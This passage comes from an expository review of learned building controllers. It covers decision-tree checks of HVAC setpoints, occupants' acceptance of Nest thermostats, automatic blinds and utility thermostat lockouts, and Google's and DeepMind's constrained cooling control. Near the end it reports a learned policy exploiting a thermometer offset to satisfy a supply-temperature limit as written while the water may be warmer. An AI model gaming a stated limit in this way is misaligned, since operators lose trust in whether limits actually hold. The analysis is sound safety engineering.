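Exactly one path leads from the top of a tree to each leaf. The algorithm follows that path, starting with every input unrestricted and narrowing the ranges at each test. If the path takes the "greater" side of the test "zone temperature ≤ 23.5" and later the "less" side of "zone temperature ≤ 26", the leaf handles zone temperatures above 23.5 and up to 26. At the end of the path, the algorithm has a range for every input, and the leaf's setpoint applies to exactly the situations within those ranges.

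Suppose that in winter this leaf returns a cooling setpoint of 24. At 25 degrees the leaf behaves correctly, because the setpoint is below the room's temperature and the equipment cools. At 23.8 degrees the room is still too warm, but the setpoint is above its temperature and the cooling stays off. The leaf therefore fails the too-warm rule, which a test at 25 degrees would not have revealed. To pass, the setpoint must be no higher than 23.5, the bottom of the leaf's range. This one comparison checks the leaf for every temperature in that range, in any weather. The equipment in the study accepts only whole degrees, so 23 is the highest setting that works.

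When a leaf fails, the algorithm replaces its setpoint with the middle of the comfort range. In winter this is 21.75, which has to be rounded to 21 or 22. The new value always passes, because a temperature inside the comfort range is below every temperature that is too warm and above every one that is too cold. An and colleagues accept that a corrected leaf may overshoot.

The printed algorithm checks only leaves whose whole temperature range is uncomfortable, although the accompanying text describes checking every leaf that an uncomfortable zone can reach. A leaf that covers 22 to 26 degrees and returns 24 has the same fault at 23.8, but the printed version would skip it. Such leaves are likely because CART puts its thresholds wherever they best separate the data, which need not be at exactly 23.5. An engineer should check every leaf whose range overlaps the uncomfortable temperatures, and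 can split an overlapping leaf at 23.5 to correct the warm part without changing the comfortable part.

The printed check also does not account for occupancy. The controller's reward gives comfort no weight when the building is empty, so a low setpoint on a cold night may be intentional, and the correction could heat empty rooms.

The tree for Pittsburgh had 599 leaves, and none failed. The tree for Tucson had 1,646, of which 88 failed the too-cold rule and were overwritten. Any of those 88 leaves could have left the heating off in a room that was too cold. No leaf in either tree failed the too-warm rule, but if the leaves hold heating setpoints, as the January tests suggest, none could have, because heating setpoints go no higher than 23 degrees and the rule applies only above 23.5.

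A tree with 1,646 leaves is tedious to read, and a smaller one might have performed just as well. Control performance stopped improving after about 100 recorded situations, and a tree fitted to 100 situations has at most 100 leaves.

### What the two rules guarantee

A tree that passes both rules always responds in the right direction, but the room may still not recover. The heater may be too small, like the toy heater at −5 degrees, or the setpoint may be too low. If the equipment lets a room settle slightly below its heating setpoint, a room with a setpoint of 16 could stay at 15.9 degrees indefinitely. This would satisfy the too-cold rule but leave the room more than four degrees below the comfort range. Requiring a setpoint of at least 20 in every cold room would prevent this, and a program could check that requirement just as easily.

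An ordinary thermostat fixed at 21 degrees satisfies both rules at every temperature. The rules therefore exclude perverse behaviour, which the Tucson tree shows is a real risk, but a controller can satisfy them without being good.

### The comfort estimate

For the third criterion, the program draws situations from the noisy records, applies the tree's setpoint and uses the building model to predict the zone's temperature 15 minutes later. The zone stayed comfortable in 94.6% of cases in Pittsburgh and 95.1% in Tucson. A building manager who had chosen a threshold of 95% would have accepted the Tucson tree and rejected the Pittsburgh tree.

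An and colleagues' proof that looking one step ahead is equivalent to looking any number of steps ahead does not hold for probabilities. Suppose a zone drifts steadily through the comfort range, leaves it on the 20th step, then returns to the start and repeats. From a random point in the drift, the chance of being comfortable after one step is 19 in 20, or 95%. But every starting point leads out of the range within 20 steps of 15 minutes each, so the chance of staying comfortable for five hours is zero. The published percentages mean only that, according to the model, about one situation in 20 leads out of the comfort range within 15 minutes.

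The same model was also used to choose the setpoints. If it underestimates how fast a room cools on windy days, it will recommend a setpoint that is too low and then predict that the room will stay warm. *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning* tested how well models fitted to historical data can predict a policy's performance before anyone runs it. For ten policies in a simulated building, the estimates were off by an average of 1.84% for energy cost and 14.1% for comfort cost.

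Even small areas of model error can cause frequent comfort violations. In *Q-DASC* (2026), a scheduler that relied on its thermal model broke the comfort limits 55% of the time on building emulators that differed from the model only under certain operating conditions, even though all its schedules were safe according to the model. The 55% can't be applied to An and colleagues' trees, because the scheduler is a different kind of controller, but their comfort estimate would also miss this kind of error.

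A proof about the neural network itself depends on the building's behaviour in the same way. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) calculates a Lipschitz constant for the network, which bounds how much its output can change for a given change in input. It combines this with a similar constant for the building to bound how far the temperature can drift per step, aiming to show that a zone that starts in the safe range stays there. But the building's constant comes from recorded data, so the certificate could fail if the building can react more sharply than it did in the records.

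### Energy, comfort and computing time

An and colleagues tested performance only in simulations of one five-zone, 463-square-metre building in January. They compared the tree with the building's default rules and with CLUE, their earlier learned controller, which accounts for the model's uncertainty. Compared with the default rules, the tree saved 149.6 kWh a month in Pittsburgh and 71.8 in Tucson, while CLUE saved 129.6 and 32.5.

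The abstract summarises this as 68.4% more energy saved, which is close to the average of a 15% larger saving in Pittsburgh and a 121% larger one in Tucson. The two cities' combined saving is 37% larger. These percentages all compare one saving with another, so none of them is a reduction in the building's energy use. Comfort improved by 14.8% on average.

As with the power-grid tree, the copy did better than the random search it imitates, and An and colleagues also attribute the improvement to removing the randomness. The tree needs only 0.19 milliseconds per decision, compared with 213 for the random search and 326 for CLUE. It can run on the cheap processors already installed in buildings, although a controller that decides every 15 minutes doesn't otherwise need the extra speed.

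### Humidity, wear and faulty sensors

The tree takes outdoor humidity as an input, but none of the criteria limits indoor humidity. Cooling equipment also removes moisture from the air, so a policy that saves energy by cooling less may leave a room unpleasantly damp even if its temperature is acceptable.

The criteria also don't limit how often the setpoint changes. The tree's inputs include neither its last setpoint nor the time since the last change, so near a threshold it can switch back and forth like the pole-balancing tree, though at most once every 15 minutes.

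A faulty sensor can defeat the purpose of both rules even when the tree follows them. If the thermometer reads two degrees too high, a room at 18.5 degrees registers as 20.5. The tree then uses a leaf meant for comfortable rooms, which may return a setpoint of 18 and leave the heating off. Every branch still passes the check, because the check compares the setpoint with the thermometer reading, not with the room's actual temperature.

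Extracted rules can at least show an engineer which sensors matter most. Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, applied rule extraction and an input-ranking method to an existing learned heating and ventilation controller. The controller's decisions depended mainly on carbon dioxide levels, which rise with the number of people in a room. A reduced model with over 70% fewer sensors behaved very similarly. An engineer would then know to maintain the carbon dioxide sensors carefully and to consider what the controller does if one sticks.

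### Rules short enough to question

Engineers need a program to check trees with hundreds of leaves. Other researchers have aimed for rules that a building engineer can read in full. This approach goes back at least to *Explainable RL and Rule Reduction for Better Building Control* (Cho and Park, 2021), which used a decision tree to turn a learned cooling controller for an existing office building into simpler rules.

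Razzano, Brandi and colleagues (2025), in *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller*, did this for the central air-handling unit of a simulated five-zone office in Turin. They copied a neural network into three small trees, with seven rules for the chilled-water temperature, six for the outdoor-air damper and nine for the chiller valve. They compared the trees with two standard control sequences published by ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. The 2006 sequence keeps the supply-air temperature and duct pressure at scheduled values. The newer Guideline 36 gradually reduces the system's output until it can no longer keep some zone at its intended temperature, and then increases the output again.

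| Controller | Electricity in July (kWh) | Of which fan (kWh) | Violations of 23–25 °C range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASHRAE 2006 | 1,179 | 213 | 9.9 |
| Guideline 36 | 1,146 | 179 | 14.8 |
| Neural network | 938 | 71 | 0.6 |
| Extracted rules | 967 | 73 | 4.1 |

The rules used 3% more electricity than the network and 16% less than Guideline 36. The fan used far less energy because the dampers in the air ducts stayed wider open. The rules' comfort violations were almost seven times the network's, but still well below those of the standard sequences.

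An engineer can check some limits in seconds. The seven water rules return temperatures between 11 and 14 degrees, within the permitted 4 to 15. Reading the rules also shows that two of them make the water colder when the forecast is cooler, whereas the standard sequences make it colder as the weather gets hotter. These two rules apply when the supply air is below 13 degrees, the core zone's damper is at most 68% open and the forecast for two hours ahead is at least 19 degrees. They set the water to 12.5 degrees if the forecast for four hours ahead is above 23 degrees, and to 11 otherwise. The forecast may be a proxy for the time of day, since low forecasts are most common in the early morning, when the system has to cool the building before people arrive. If so, the rules could chill the water unnecessarily on a cool afternoon.

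The water rules use only the east zone's room temperature. A hot west zone in the afternoon would not directly affect the water temperature, although other parts of the system would respond to the heat.

Razzano and colleagues extracted the rules from a simulation of July and tested them on the same July, with perfect weather forecasts. Even so, one of the seven water rules was never used. The building had reached the conditions for that rule when the network controlled it, but never did under the extracted rules. An engineer can read the unused rule, but the test doesn't show how the building behaves when that rule applies.

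The comparison also depends on how well someone has set up the standard sequence. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) compared its controller with basic and tuned versions of Guideline 36. On three sets of simulated scenarios, the controller's score (lower is better) was 33%, 29% and 40% below the basic version's, but only 10%, 4% and 17% below the tuned version's.

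Rules extracted from a learned controller may still work in buildings it wasn't trained for. Piscitelli, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting a transferable rule-based controller from deep reinforcement learning agents*, extracted rules for a heat pump with a storage tank and applied them unchanged in eight simulated scenarios with different climates, occupancy and tank sizes. In every scenario, the rules cut energy use by at least 7% compared with standard rules. On average, they achieved 74% of the energy savings of networks trained specifically for each scenario.

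*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) describes a method for keeping such trees small. It grows one leaf at a time, always the one whose choices differ most from the teacher's, which avoids unnecessary tests for easy situations. During training, each test is gradual and sends a situation left with probability σ(α(*x*·*w* + *b*)), where *x* is the list of inputs, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, α sets how sharp the boundary is, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. After training, the method keeps only the input with the largest weight in each test, which turns the test into an ordinary threshold. This step can change decisions, so an engineer has to check the final tree, which is feasible by hand with seven tests and eight leaves.

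The simplest extracted policy is a timetable. In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues (2025) averaged a learned controller's settings over blocks of up to eight hours. This lost little performance in simulation, because buildings warm and cool slowly. Even one setting for a whole week beat the building's existing schedule, which mostly shows how poor that schedule was. They tested each timetable on the same two weeks they had derived it from, so it was already fitted to the weather in the test.

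### Trials in real buildings

The results for all these extracted rules and timetables come from simulation. The nearest physical trial is *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024), which ran a decision tree on a home battery and an emulated car charger, alongside conventional rules, a predictive controller and a learned policy with a safety layer. An evolutionary-style search produced this tree directly, rather than by copying a network.

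Learned controllers that have not been converted into rules have progressed further toward use in real buildings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) trained a neural network entirely in a simulation of a particular house, then used it to heat the real, occupied house without further training. Temperatures stayed within the desired ranges during the evaluation. *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls* (Coraci, Brandi and colleagues, 2025) reduced the risk of the first days in a real building by having the controller start by imitating the existing rules. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a deployed system that learns on site to control cooling valves within fixed safety limits.

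These projects rely on limits outside the learned policy. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a fixed layer blocked every setpoint below 17 degrees in an occupied house. The paper concludes that the layer kept the house from ever reaching unsafe temperatures, but the layer guaranteed only the setpoint. If the heating had broken down on a cold night, the house would have got colder with the thermostat still set to 17 degrees.

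## Automatic thermostats and blinds: what occupants accept

A program can check that every branch of a setpoint tree warms a cold room, but not whether the people in the room will leave the controller on. When someone changes the setpoint or raises a blind by hand, the building's log records only an override. The occupant may not have foreseen the controller's action, may not have understood the reason for it, or may have understood it and disliked the resulting temperature or light. Engineers need to know the cause because the remedies differ. An explanation might help an occupant who didn't understand the action, but it won't help one who is cold. Some people can't reverse the controller's action, so their objections don't appear in a count of overrides.

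### Living with the Nest

The Nest, which went on sale in the United States in October 2011 for $249, was the country's first mass-market thermostat to use machine learning. It recorded how people adjusted the temperature, built a schedule from those adjustments in about a week, and kept adapting it. A separate feature, Auto-Away, switched to an energy-saving temperature after a motion sensor had detected no movement for about two hours.

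Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed a Nest thermostat. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. Most people liked the Nest overall, largely because of its display and phone app. They were less happy with how it learned their settings. Nine people found that it did this well enough, and eight found that it did not. Many of the nine kept regular hours or a steady temperature, so the thermostat had little to learn.

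One man told the researchers in February 2012 that his Nest thermostat worked well, so a three-week trial at the start would have recorded him as a satisfied user. By August he was thinking of removing it and said, "I feel like I've lost control over it." His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her, and the thermostat treated this as a daily habit.

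Auto-Away sometimes switched on while people were home and stayed off while they were out. A man working at home felt hot and found the room at about 27 degrees because the thermostat had switched to its away setting. He turned the feature off, but walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours in case that hadn't worked. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had run all day in his empty home, but he still left Auto-Away off. In four of the ten diary households, the feature at some point failed to switch on while everyone was out.

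Other users found ways to control what the thermostat learned. One erased his schedule and then made at most three changes a day, so the thermostat would learn only those. Another entered his schedule by hand because he didn't want the Nest to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature too high or too low.

These people had chosen the device, and most were affluent and technically skilled. The main user was a man in 18 of the 19 households. Tenants whose landlord installs such a thermostat would probably find it at least as confusing.

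Many of the users could not tell whether they had saved energy. Nest's white paper reports savings of 19.8% on cooling and 16.2% on heating in peak seasons. These savings are relative to a thermostat held constantly at the household's 90th-percentile temperature, close to the most comfortable setting the household ever used. A household that already turned its heating down at night would save less.

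### A month of heating by reinforcement learning

Few people have lived with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, count only 43 days of earlier published tests in residential buildings. Their test ran from January 23 to February 23, 2025, in the Indiana house where the setpoint could not go below 17 degrees. The occupants had asked for 18 degrees between midnight and 6 a.m. and 20 degrees otherwise. They could fill in a short survey whenever they felt uncomfortable.

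The occupants reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, when the house had turned cold and the controller was still adjusting. The other two came in mid-February, when the setpoint and the room were both at 18 degrees, the temperature the occupants had said they preferred for that time. The controller would have stayed within a verified limit based on that preference even though the occupants were uncomfortable.

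The controller kept the house at 18.3 degrees on average, although the occupants' schedule averaged 19.5. Compared with the house's normal operation, it saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.4%. Correcting for the lower indoor temperature reduces the estimate to 8.0%, so much of the saving came from keeping the house colder. A conventional predictive controller, tested in the same house two years earlier, saved 18.1%, or 11.3% after the same correction, and kept the house at 19.1 degrees.

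Three complaints from one household are too few to establish a complaint rate. But the test does show that a learned controller can adapt continually without using complaints. This one updated itself every midnight from data on temperatures and electricity use, and it did not receive the survey responses.

### Blinds that people switched off

Heating works slowly and mostly out of sight, but a motorised blind moves beside someone who is trying to work. Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues followed 40 Dutch offices with automatic exterior blinds for five months (*Building automation and perceived control*, 2014). Occupants could override the blinds or switch off the automatic mode, and in most of the offices they switched it off permanently.

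The researchers recorded 3,433 adjustments, of which users made 73.6%. This share is not an override rate, because most of these offices had the automatic mode off, and every adjustment is then the user's own. Switching the automatic mode off and leaving it off is better evidence of rejection. It also significantly affects the building's energy use, according to simulations based on the same offices by Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues in *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption*.

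People who kept the automatic mode rated their comfort slightly higher than those who worked the blinds by hand. The automation may have made them more comfortable, or the people it suited may have been the ones who kept it. The ratings can't distinguish these explanations because the offices were not randomly assigned to a mode.

Reinhart and Voss (2003), in *Monitoring manual control of electric lighting and blinds*, observed ten German offices from March to December 2000. Occupants accepted automatic opening of the blinds more readily than automatic closing. When the system lowered the blinds to keep out the sun, occupants raised them again in 88% of cases.

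Some trials went better. *Office Worker Response to an Automated Venetian Blind and Electric Lighting System* (1998) reports that most of the 14 office workers were satisfied with a prototype that controlled blinds and lights together, and that there were few complaints. This pilot study shows that acceptance is possible, but with only 14 people it gives little indication of how common acceptance would be.

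### When the utility changes the setpoint

Electricity companies run demand-response programmes, which pay households to use less power when supply is short. In some, the company changes the thermostat's setpoint remotely for a few hours. A household can usually override the change but then loses the payment. Up to 30% of households override it, according to a 2017 industry figure cited in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (Pathak, Kang and colleagues, 2025). That figure is an upper limit, so the typical rate may be lower.

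To learn why people intervene, Pathak and colleagues sent short phone surveys to the adults in 20 American households, some at random times and some just after a thermostat adjustment. In 220 of the 528 completed surveys, respondents gave a reason for something they had done in the past hour, such as opening a window or changing clothes. In 118 of those answers, the reason was feeling too hot or too cold. Others mentioned the weather outside (36), another member of the household (19) or a routine (18), and only one mentioned money. Almost half the answers involved at least one motive other than temperature, so even a controller that predicted comfort perfectly would miss many reasons for acting. However, the surveys covered everyday behaviour, and people may have other reasons during a demand-response event.

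In some emergencies, authorities only ask households to use less energy. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) examined smart-thermostat data from one such appeal, counting a heating setting of 65°F (about 18°C) or lower as compliance. It found no large change in how many households put their thermostat on hold, used its automatic mode or turned the furnace off. People may have had no need to disable anything partly because the appeal left the decision to each household.

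On August 30, 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of 22,000 Colorado customers for hours during hot weather (Denver7, *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*). The customers had joined a voluntary programme that let Xcel adjust their thermostats in exchange for a $100 credit and $25 a year. They could override the adjustments except in an "energy emergency" (Washington Examiner, *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’*, 2022). Xcel declared an emergency that day after a power plant went offline, the first in Colorado since the programme began (KNSI, *22000 Colorado Xcel Energy customers lose control of thermostat*, 2022).

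One customer told Denver7 that his thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C) while it was 90°F (32°C) outside. He had always been able to override similar messages before. Dozens of customers complained on social media, some reporting 88°F (31°C) indoors. Xcel replied that the programme was voluntary.

The reply is accurate, but the customers had agreed to a condition that none of them had yet experienced in Colorado. They had learned from every earlier event that the override worked. If Xcel had also locked the setpoint at 26 degrees in the hottest homes, the air conditioners there may have been failing to reach it as well.

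### Telling the causes apart

The man who found his room at 27 degrees hadn't foreseen the change, didn't know what was happening and disliked the result. He could reverse it, and did. Interviews like his show that all these causes occur, but not how many people would have left Auto-Away on if, for instance, it had notified them first. To find out, researchers have to vary one cause and hold the others constant.

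*Automated blinds with light feedback to increase occupant satisfaction and energy saving* (Meerbeek, de Bakker and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people corrected automatic blinds less often when the blinds displayed their status and what they were about to do. If the blinds otherwise moved in the same way, better blind positions can't explain the drop in corrections. People may have made fewer corrections because they could foresee the movements or because they understood them, since the display helped with both. Separating these explanations would require one group that gets a warning without a reason and another that gets the reason only after the blinds move.

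The German offices provide a rough test of whether people dislike the result. The same people experienced both openings and closings under the same automatic system, and had no more reason to expect one than the other. They accepted the openings but reversed the closings, which suggests that they minded losing daylight or the view. A recent laboratory experiment shows that this preference is not universal.

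In that experiment, reported in *User interaction with smart glazing* (2025), de la Barra, Luna-Navarro and colleagues seated 30 volunteers one at a time beside a window that could darken or clear electronically. Each person experienced both changes at two speeds, 1 second and 10 seconds, always under an overcast sky to rule out glare. More people overrode the clearing than the darkening, the opposite of what happened in the German offices.

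The faster change led to more overrides in both directions, although the window ended up in the same state at either speed. In questionnaires, people rated the slow and fast changes similarly. An engineer who relied on a survey would therefore miss that the speed of an action can provoke overrides. The volunteers also looked towards the window while it was changing, which suggests that the change distracted them.

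*Dynamic façades* (Luna-Navarro, Hunt and Overend, 2022) reviews earlier work in which explaining automatic actions made people more willing to accept them. It also cites evidence that movement and noise disturb people even when they realise the system is acting for their benefit.

The Colorado lockout is the clearest case of people being unable to reverse an automatic action. The thermostat displayed the reason, and customers had seen such messages during ordinary events, when they could still override the setting. But the heat wave and the hours-long lockout also made the result worse than usual, so the complaints can't be attributed to the lack of an override alone. A fair comparison would need equally hot homes with and without an override, or a laboratory task that stands in for the thermostat, as in experiments that let people modify an algorithm's output.

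One Nest user's account is slight evidence that choice matters in itself. He noticed that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day, so he raised the setting by one degree and saw the running time fall to six or seven hours. He was less comfortable but didn't mind, because it had been his own "conscious decision".

### Overrides as training data

An override shows that someone wanted a different setting at that moment, but not whether they will want it tomorrow. Suppose a thermostat has learned an evening setpoint of 21 degrees, and after every override it moves that setpoint halfway to the temperature the person chose. On Monday the household has a guest who feels the cold, and someone turns the thermostat up to 24. On Tuesday the guest has left, but the thermostat is now set to 22.5, so someone turns it back down to 21. On Wednesday it is set to 21.75, and someone turns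 it down to 21 again. On Thursday it is set to about 21.4, which is close enough that nobody changes it.

One unusual evening has led to two further overrides and a setpoint that stays almost half a degree higher. Predicting the thermostat that week would have required knowing the updating rule and remembering every adjustment. A thermostat fixed at 21 degrees would have needed one override on Monday and, if it returned to its schedule overnight, none afterwards.

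When two people share a thermostat, the learned setpoint may never settle. If one always turns it to 20 degrees and the other to 22, and they take turns, the learned value ends up alternating between about 20.7 and 21.3. Both find it wrong every time, and to each of them the thermostat seems to ignore their adjustments.

An override can also cause a controller to learn a building's physics incorrectly. Mulayim and colleagues warn that if a command never reaches the thermostat but the controller records it as carried out, the controller learns a false relationship between its actions and the room's temperature. An override that the controller doesn't register would have the same effect. If the controller had called for 18 degrees and someone chose 21, it might overestimate how easily the house warms up. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using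 the data for training.

Learning also makes faults harder to recognise. One Nest user had often pressed the button to tell the thermostat he was at home. When Auto-Away later stopped coming on, he suspected he had taught it not to. Months later, he concluded that the thermostat was badly placed to detect people. Another user deleted the temporary changes from his schedule, found that the Nest no longer learned anything, and assumed it was his own fault.

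Simulations tend to make learning from overrides look easier than it is with real people. In *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025), a controller learned simulated occupants' preferences from their feedback and then needed few manual overrides. Real people also press buttons for reasons unrelated to comfort. One Nest owner constantly adjusted the temperature in the first week because it was fun, then found that the thermostat's schedule was "all over the map".

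An evening override may also change the policy by morning, so the engineer has to repeat any check after each update or rely on a fixed layer that learning can't alter. Neither measure makes the thermostat easier for users to predict.

### Fixed rules or adaptation with an easy override

The argument for fixed, simple behaviour is that people only have to learn it once. In one of the test set-ups used by Luna-Navarro and colleagues, the blinds come down when sunlight on the façade has exceeded 250 watts per square metre for 15 minutes, and go up again when it has stayed below that level for 15 minutes. An occupant can't measure the sunlight but will soon notice that the blinds come down in strong sun and stay down when a cloud passes. An engineer only has to check the rule once, because it doesn't change.

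The Dutch offices show the weakness of this argument. Their blinds had simple automation, and most people turned it off. The weather explained only a small part of how people adjusted the blinds themselves. The strongest reported correlation, between the duration of sunshine and how often they lowered the blinds, was 0.354, or about 13% of the variation. A fixed rule based on sunshine alone would therefore often have gone against what people wanted, and it would have done so every day for the people it didn't suit.

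The argument for adaptive controllers is that people differ. Reinhart and Voss found that each person followed a consistent strategy for lighting and blinds, but that the light level at which people switched on the lamps varied widely. A controller could learn each person's habits. Asking people in advance is a poor substitute, because when de la Barra and colleagues grouped their volunteers by background knowledge and stated preferences, the groups were poor predictors of who would override the window.

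Adaptation works best where few people share a space. According to a control design guide from IEA SHC, the International Energy Agency's solar heating and cooling programme, fully user-adaptive control is acceptable in private spaces with a limited number of occupants. Even there, an override has to last long enough to be useful. Luna-Navarro and colleagues' blinds stay under manual control for 30 minutes after an override. Someone who wanted them up from one o'clock to five on a sunny afternoon would have to raise them six to eight times, depending on whether the 15-minute count restarts after each pause, but could switch the automation off permanently with one press.

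Yang and Newman propose letting users flag an override as an exception, so the thermostat applies it but doesn't learn from it. In the example with the guest, a flag on Monday would have kept the setpoint at 21 degrees for the rest of the week. They point out that people may not know at the time whether a change is exceptional, and that nobody has yet worked out when to ask them.

Another option is to delay learning from overrides. A thermostat could obey every override immediately but keep its schedule unchanged for a week, then propose a revised schedule that takes effect only if the household agrees. People would know that Tuesday evening's schedule will be the same as last Tuesday's, and engineers could check the proposal before it took effect. The household would have an outdated schedule for a few days after its routine changed, and someone would have to read the proposal. Yang and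 Newman found that most users paid less attention to the schedule once they had settled in, so many proposals might go unanswered.

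## Large cooling plants: guaranteed limits and predicted limits

Unlike most households, a large cooling plant has operators whose job is to watch its controller, and a learned policy can run there only if they allow it. The plant usually cools water and pumps it to wherever heat must be removed. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, take heat out of the water, and outdoor cooling towers release that heat into the air by evaporation. Hand-written rules normally determine which machines run and at what setpoints.

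### From advice to direct control at Google

From 2016, a neural network developed by Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators carried them out by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned from the advice, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines. But following it took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work, which meant letting the system control the cooling directly.

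The system that Google then put in control reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. Software in the cloud picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy a list of limits written by the operators. The data centre's local control system checks the instructions against its own list of limits before carrying them out. This second check can catch a programming error in the cloud software, but not a limit missing from both lists or a permitted command that overheats the servers because a prediction was wrong.

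Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, but only two can stop a bad command before it reaches the equipment. One is this double check, and the other discards any action in which the software has low confidence. The rest detect trouble or limit its consequences. Software monitors the safety limits continuously, and if the learned controller breaks one, the plant switches automatically and gradually to a neutral state. The cloud and the plant stay in constant contact, the old rules remain available as a backup, and operators can override the system at any time.

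Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. The reported improvement in energy use per unit of cooling still grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. This compares the plants with their own past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the improvement. In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) note that critics had faulted Google's earlier claim that the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%, because it lacked peer review and reproducibility. Jadhav and Liu consider a 17.9% cost reduction from conventional predictive control at Google's data centres better documented.

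Their own simulation gives an idea of how much a safety limit can reduce savings. They optimised the cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, without a learned policy. Realistic restrictions on how fast pumps and temperatures could change lowered the savings from 30.1% to 27.8%, so this action constraint removed less than a tenth of the benefit. Frontier's pumps were moving 2.9 times as much water as thermal safety required, and slow adjustments can remove most of that waste.

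### Searching 100,000 commands

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, adapted Google's method for two commercial sites. One was a chiller plant serving several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Cooling demand in such places changes with the number of people present, whereas in a data centre it is fairly steady.

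Every five minutes the policy chooses 12 settings, including the temperature of the water leaving each chiller and the number of pumps in use. The program runs a new search each time, starting with up to 100,000 combinations that all satisfy the action constraints, rather than using a single network to turn measurements into settings.

Ten neural networks then evaluate every combination. They have the same design and the same training data, but they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Each predicts the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes. For each of the 24 outcome constraints, it also predicts the highest or lowest value that the relevant sensor will reach in that time. If μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ their standard deviation and *u* an upper limit, the program keeps the combination only if

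μ + ασ ≤ *u*,

where α sets the size of the safety margin. Luo and colleagues used α = 1.

Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F (about 7°C). For one combination, the networks predict 44.6°F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3°F. The program keeps this combination because the sum is 44.9°F. For another, the networks predict 44.5°F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6°F. The program discards it because the sum is 45.1°F, even though the average prediction is lower.

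The program then usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar margin for differences between the networks' predictions. In 5% of decisions, it explores by choosing at random, favoring combinations that might save a lot of energy but for which the predictions differ. These experiments provide necessary data for the networks, and they have passed the same filters as every other command.

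One standard deviation is a thin margin. If the true values were spread around the average in a bell curve with that standard deviation, a combination that only just passed would break the limit about one time in six. The standard deviation also measures how much the networks' predictions differ from each other, not how far they are from the true value. Ten networks trained on readings from the same faulty sensor can all make the same wrong prediction. A program that picks the best of 100,000 predictions also tends to pick ones that are too optimistic, which is a reason for the second margin.

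### Fifty-nine guarantees and twenty-four predictions

The 59 action constraints are inequalities such as "the setpoint of chiller 1 must be at most 42°F". Some also involve current measurements or values chosen by the facility manager. The program tests every combination against the constraints before it uses the networks, so no error in the networks can lead to a forbidden command.

A typical outcome constraint requires a temperature sensor's highest reading over the coming period to be at most 45°F. Since the weather and the cooling load also affect the reading, Luo and colleagues claim only that the policy keeps these limits if the predictions are correct. They considered penalizing violations in the reward, but found it very hard to get specific figures for the penalties from the people involved. They could use a method without a guarantee because small violations were acceptable.

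The networks' 15-minute predictions also had to look far enough ahead for each limit. They were long enough for water flow, which responds to a new setpoint within about five minutes. But the chillers were not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a controller should stop one only if the others can meet the cooling demand for the next two hours, which is further ahead than the networks predict. Luo and colleagues left this decision to hand-written rules based on expert knowledge and past data. They also removed control of the order in which the chillers start and stop, which can change only every few weeks, from the system.

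Outcome constraints depend on accurate sensors. In some cases a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where a 45°F limit applied. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F on the pipe. This saved energy and satisfied the limit as written, but if the pipe's thermometer was the faulty one, the water was at 47°F. Once someone corrects the chiller's thermometer, a setpoint of 47°F gives 47°F on the pipe, but the networks may continue to predict 45°F until they have enough new data.

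### Writing the limits down

Facility managers could easily look at a situation and say whether something was wrong with it. Listing every limit in advance was much harder, and nobody had ever asked them to do it with mathematical precision. Luo and colleagues drew up the list with them and with Trane in numerous discussions. One of the resulting constraints on a temperature *t*₁ was

*t*₁ ≤ min(*h*₃, 3 + max(*h*₁, min(*l*₁, *l*₁ + (*h*₁ − *l*₁)/(*h*₂ − *l*₂) × (*o*₁ − *l*₂)))).

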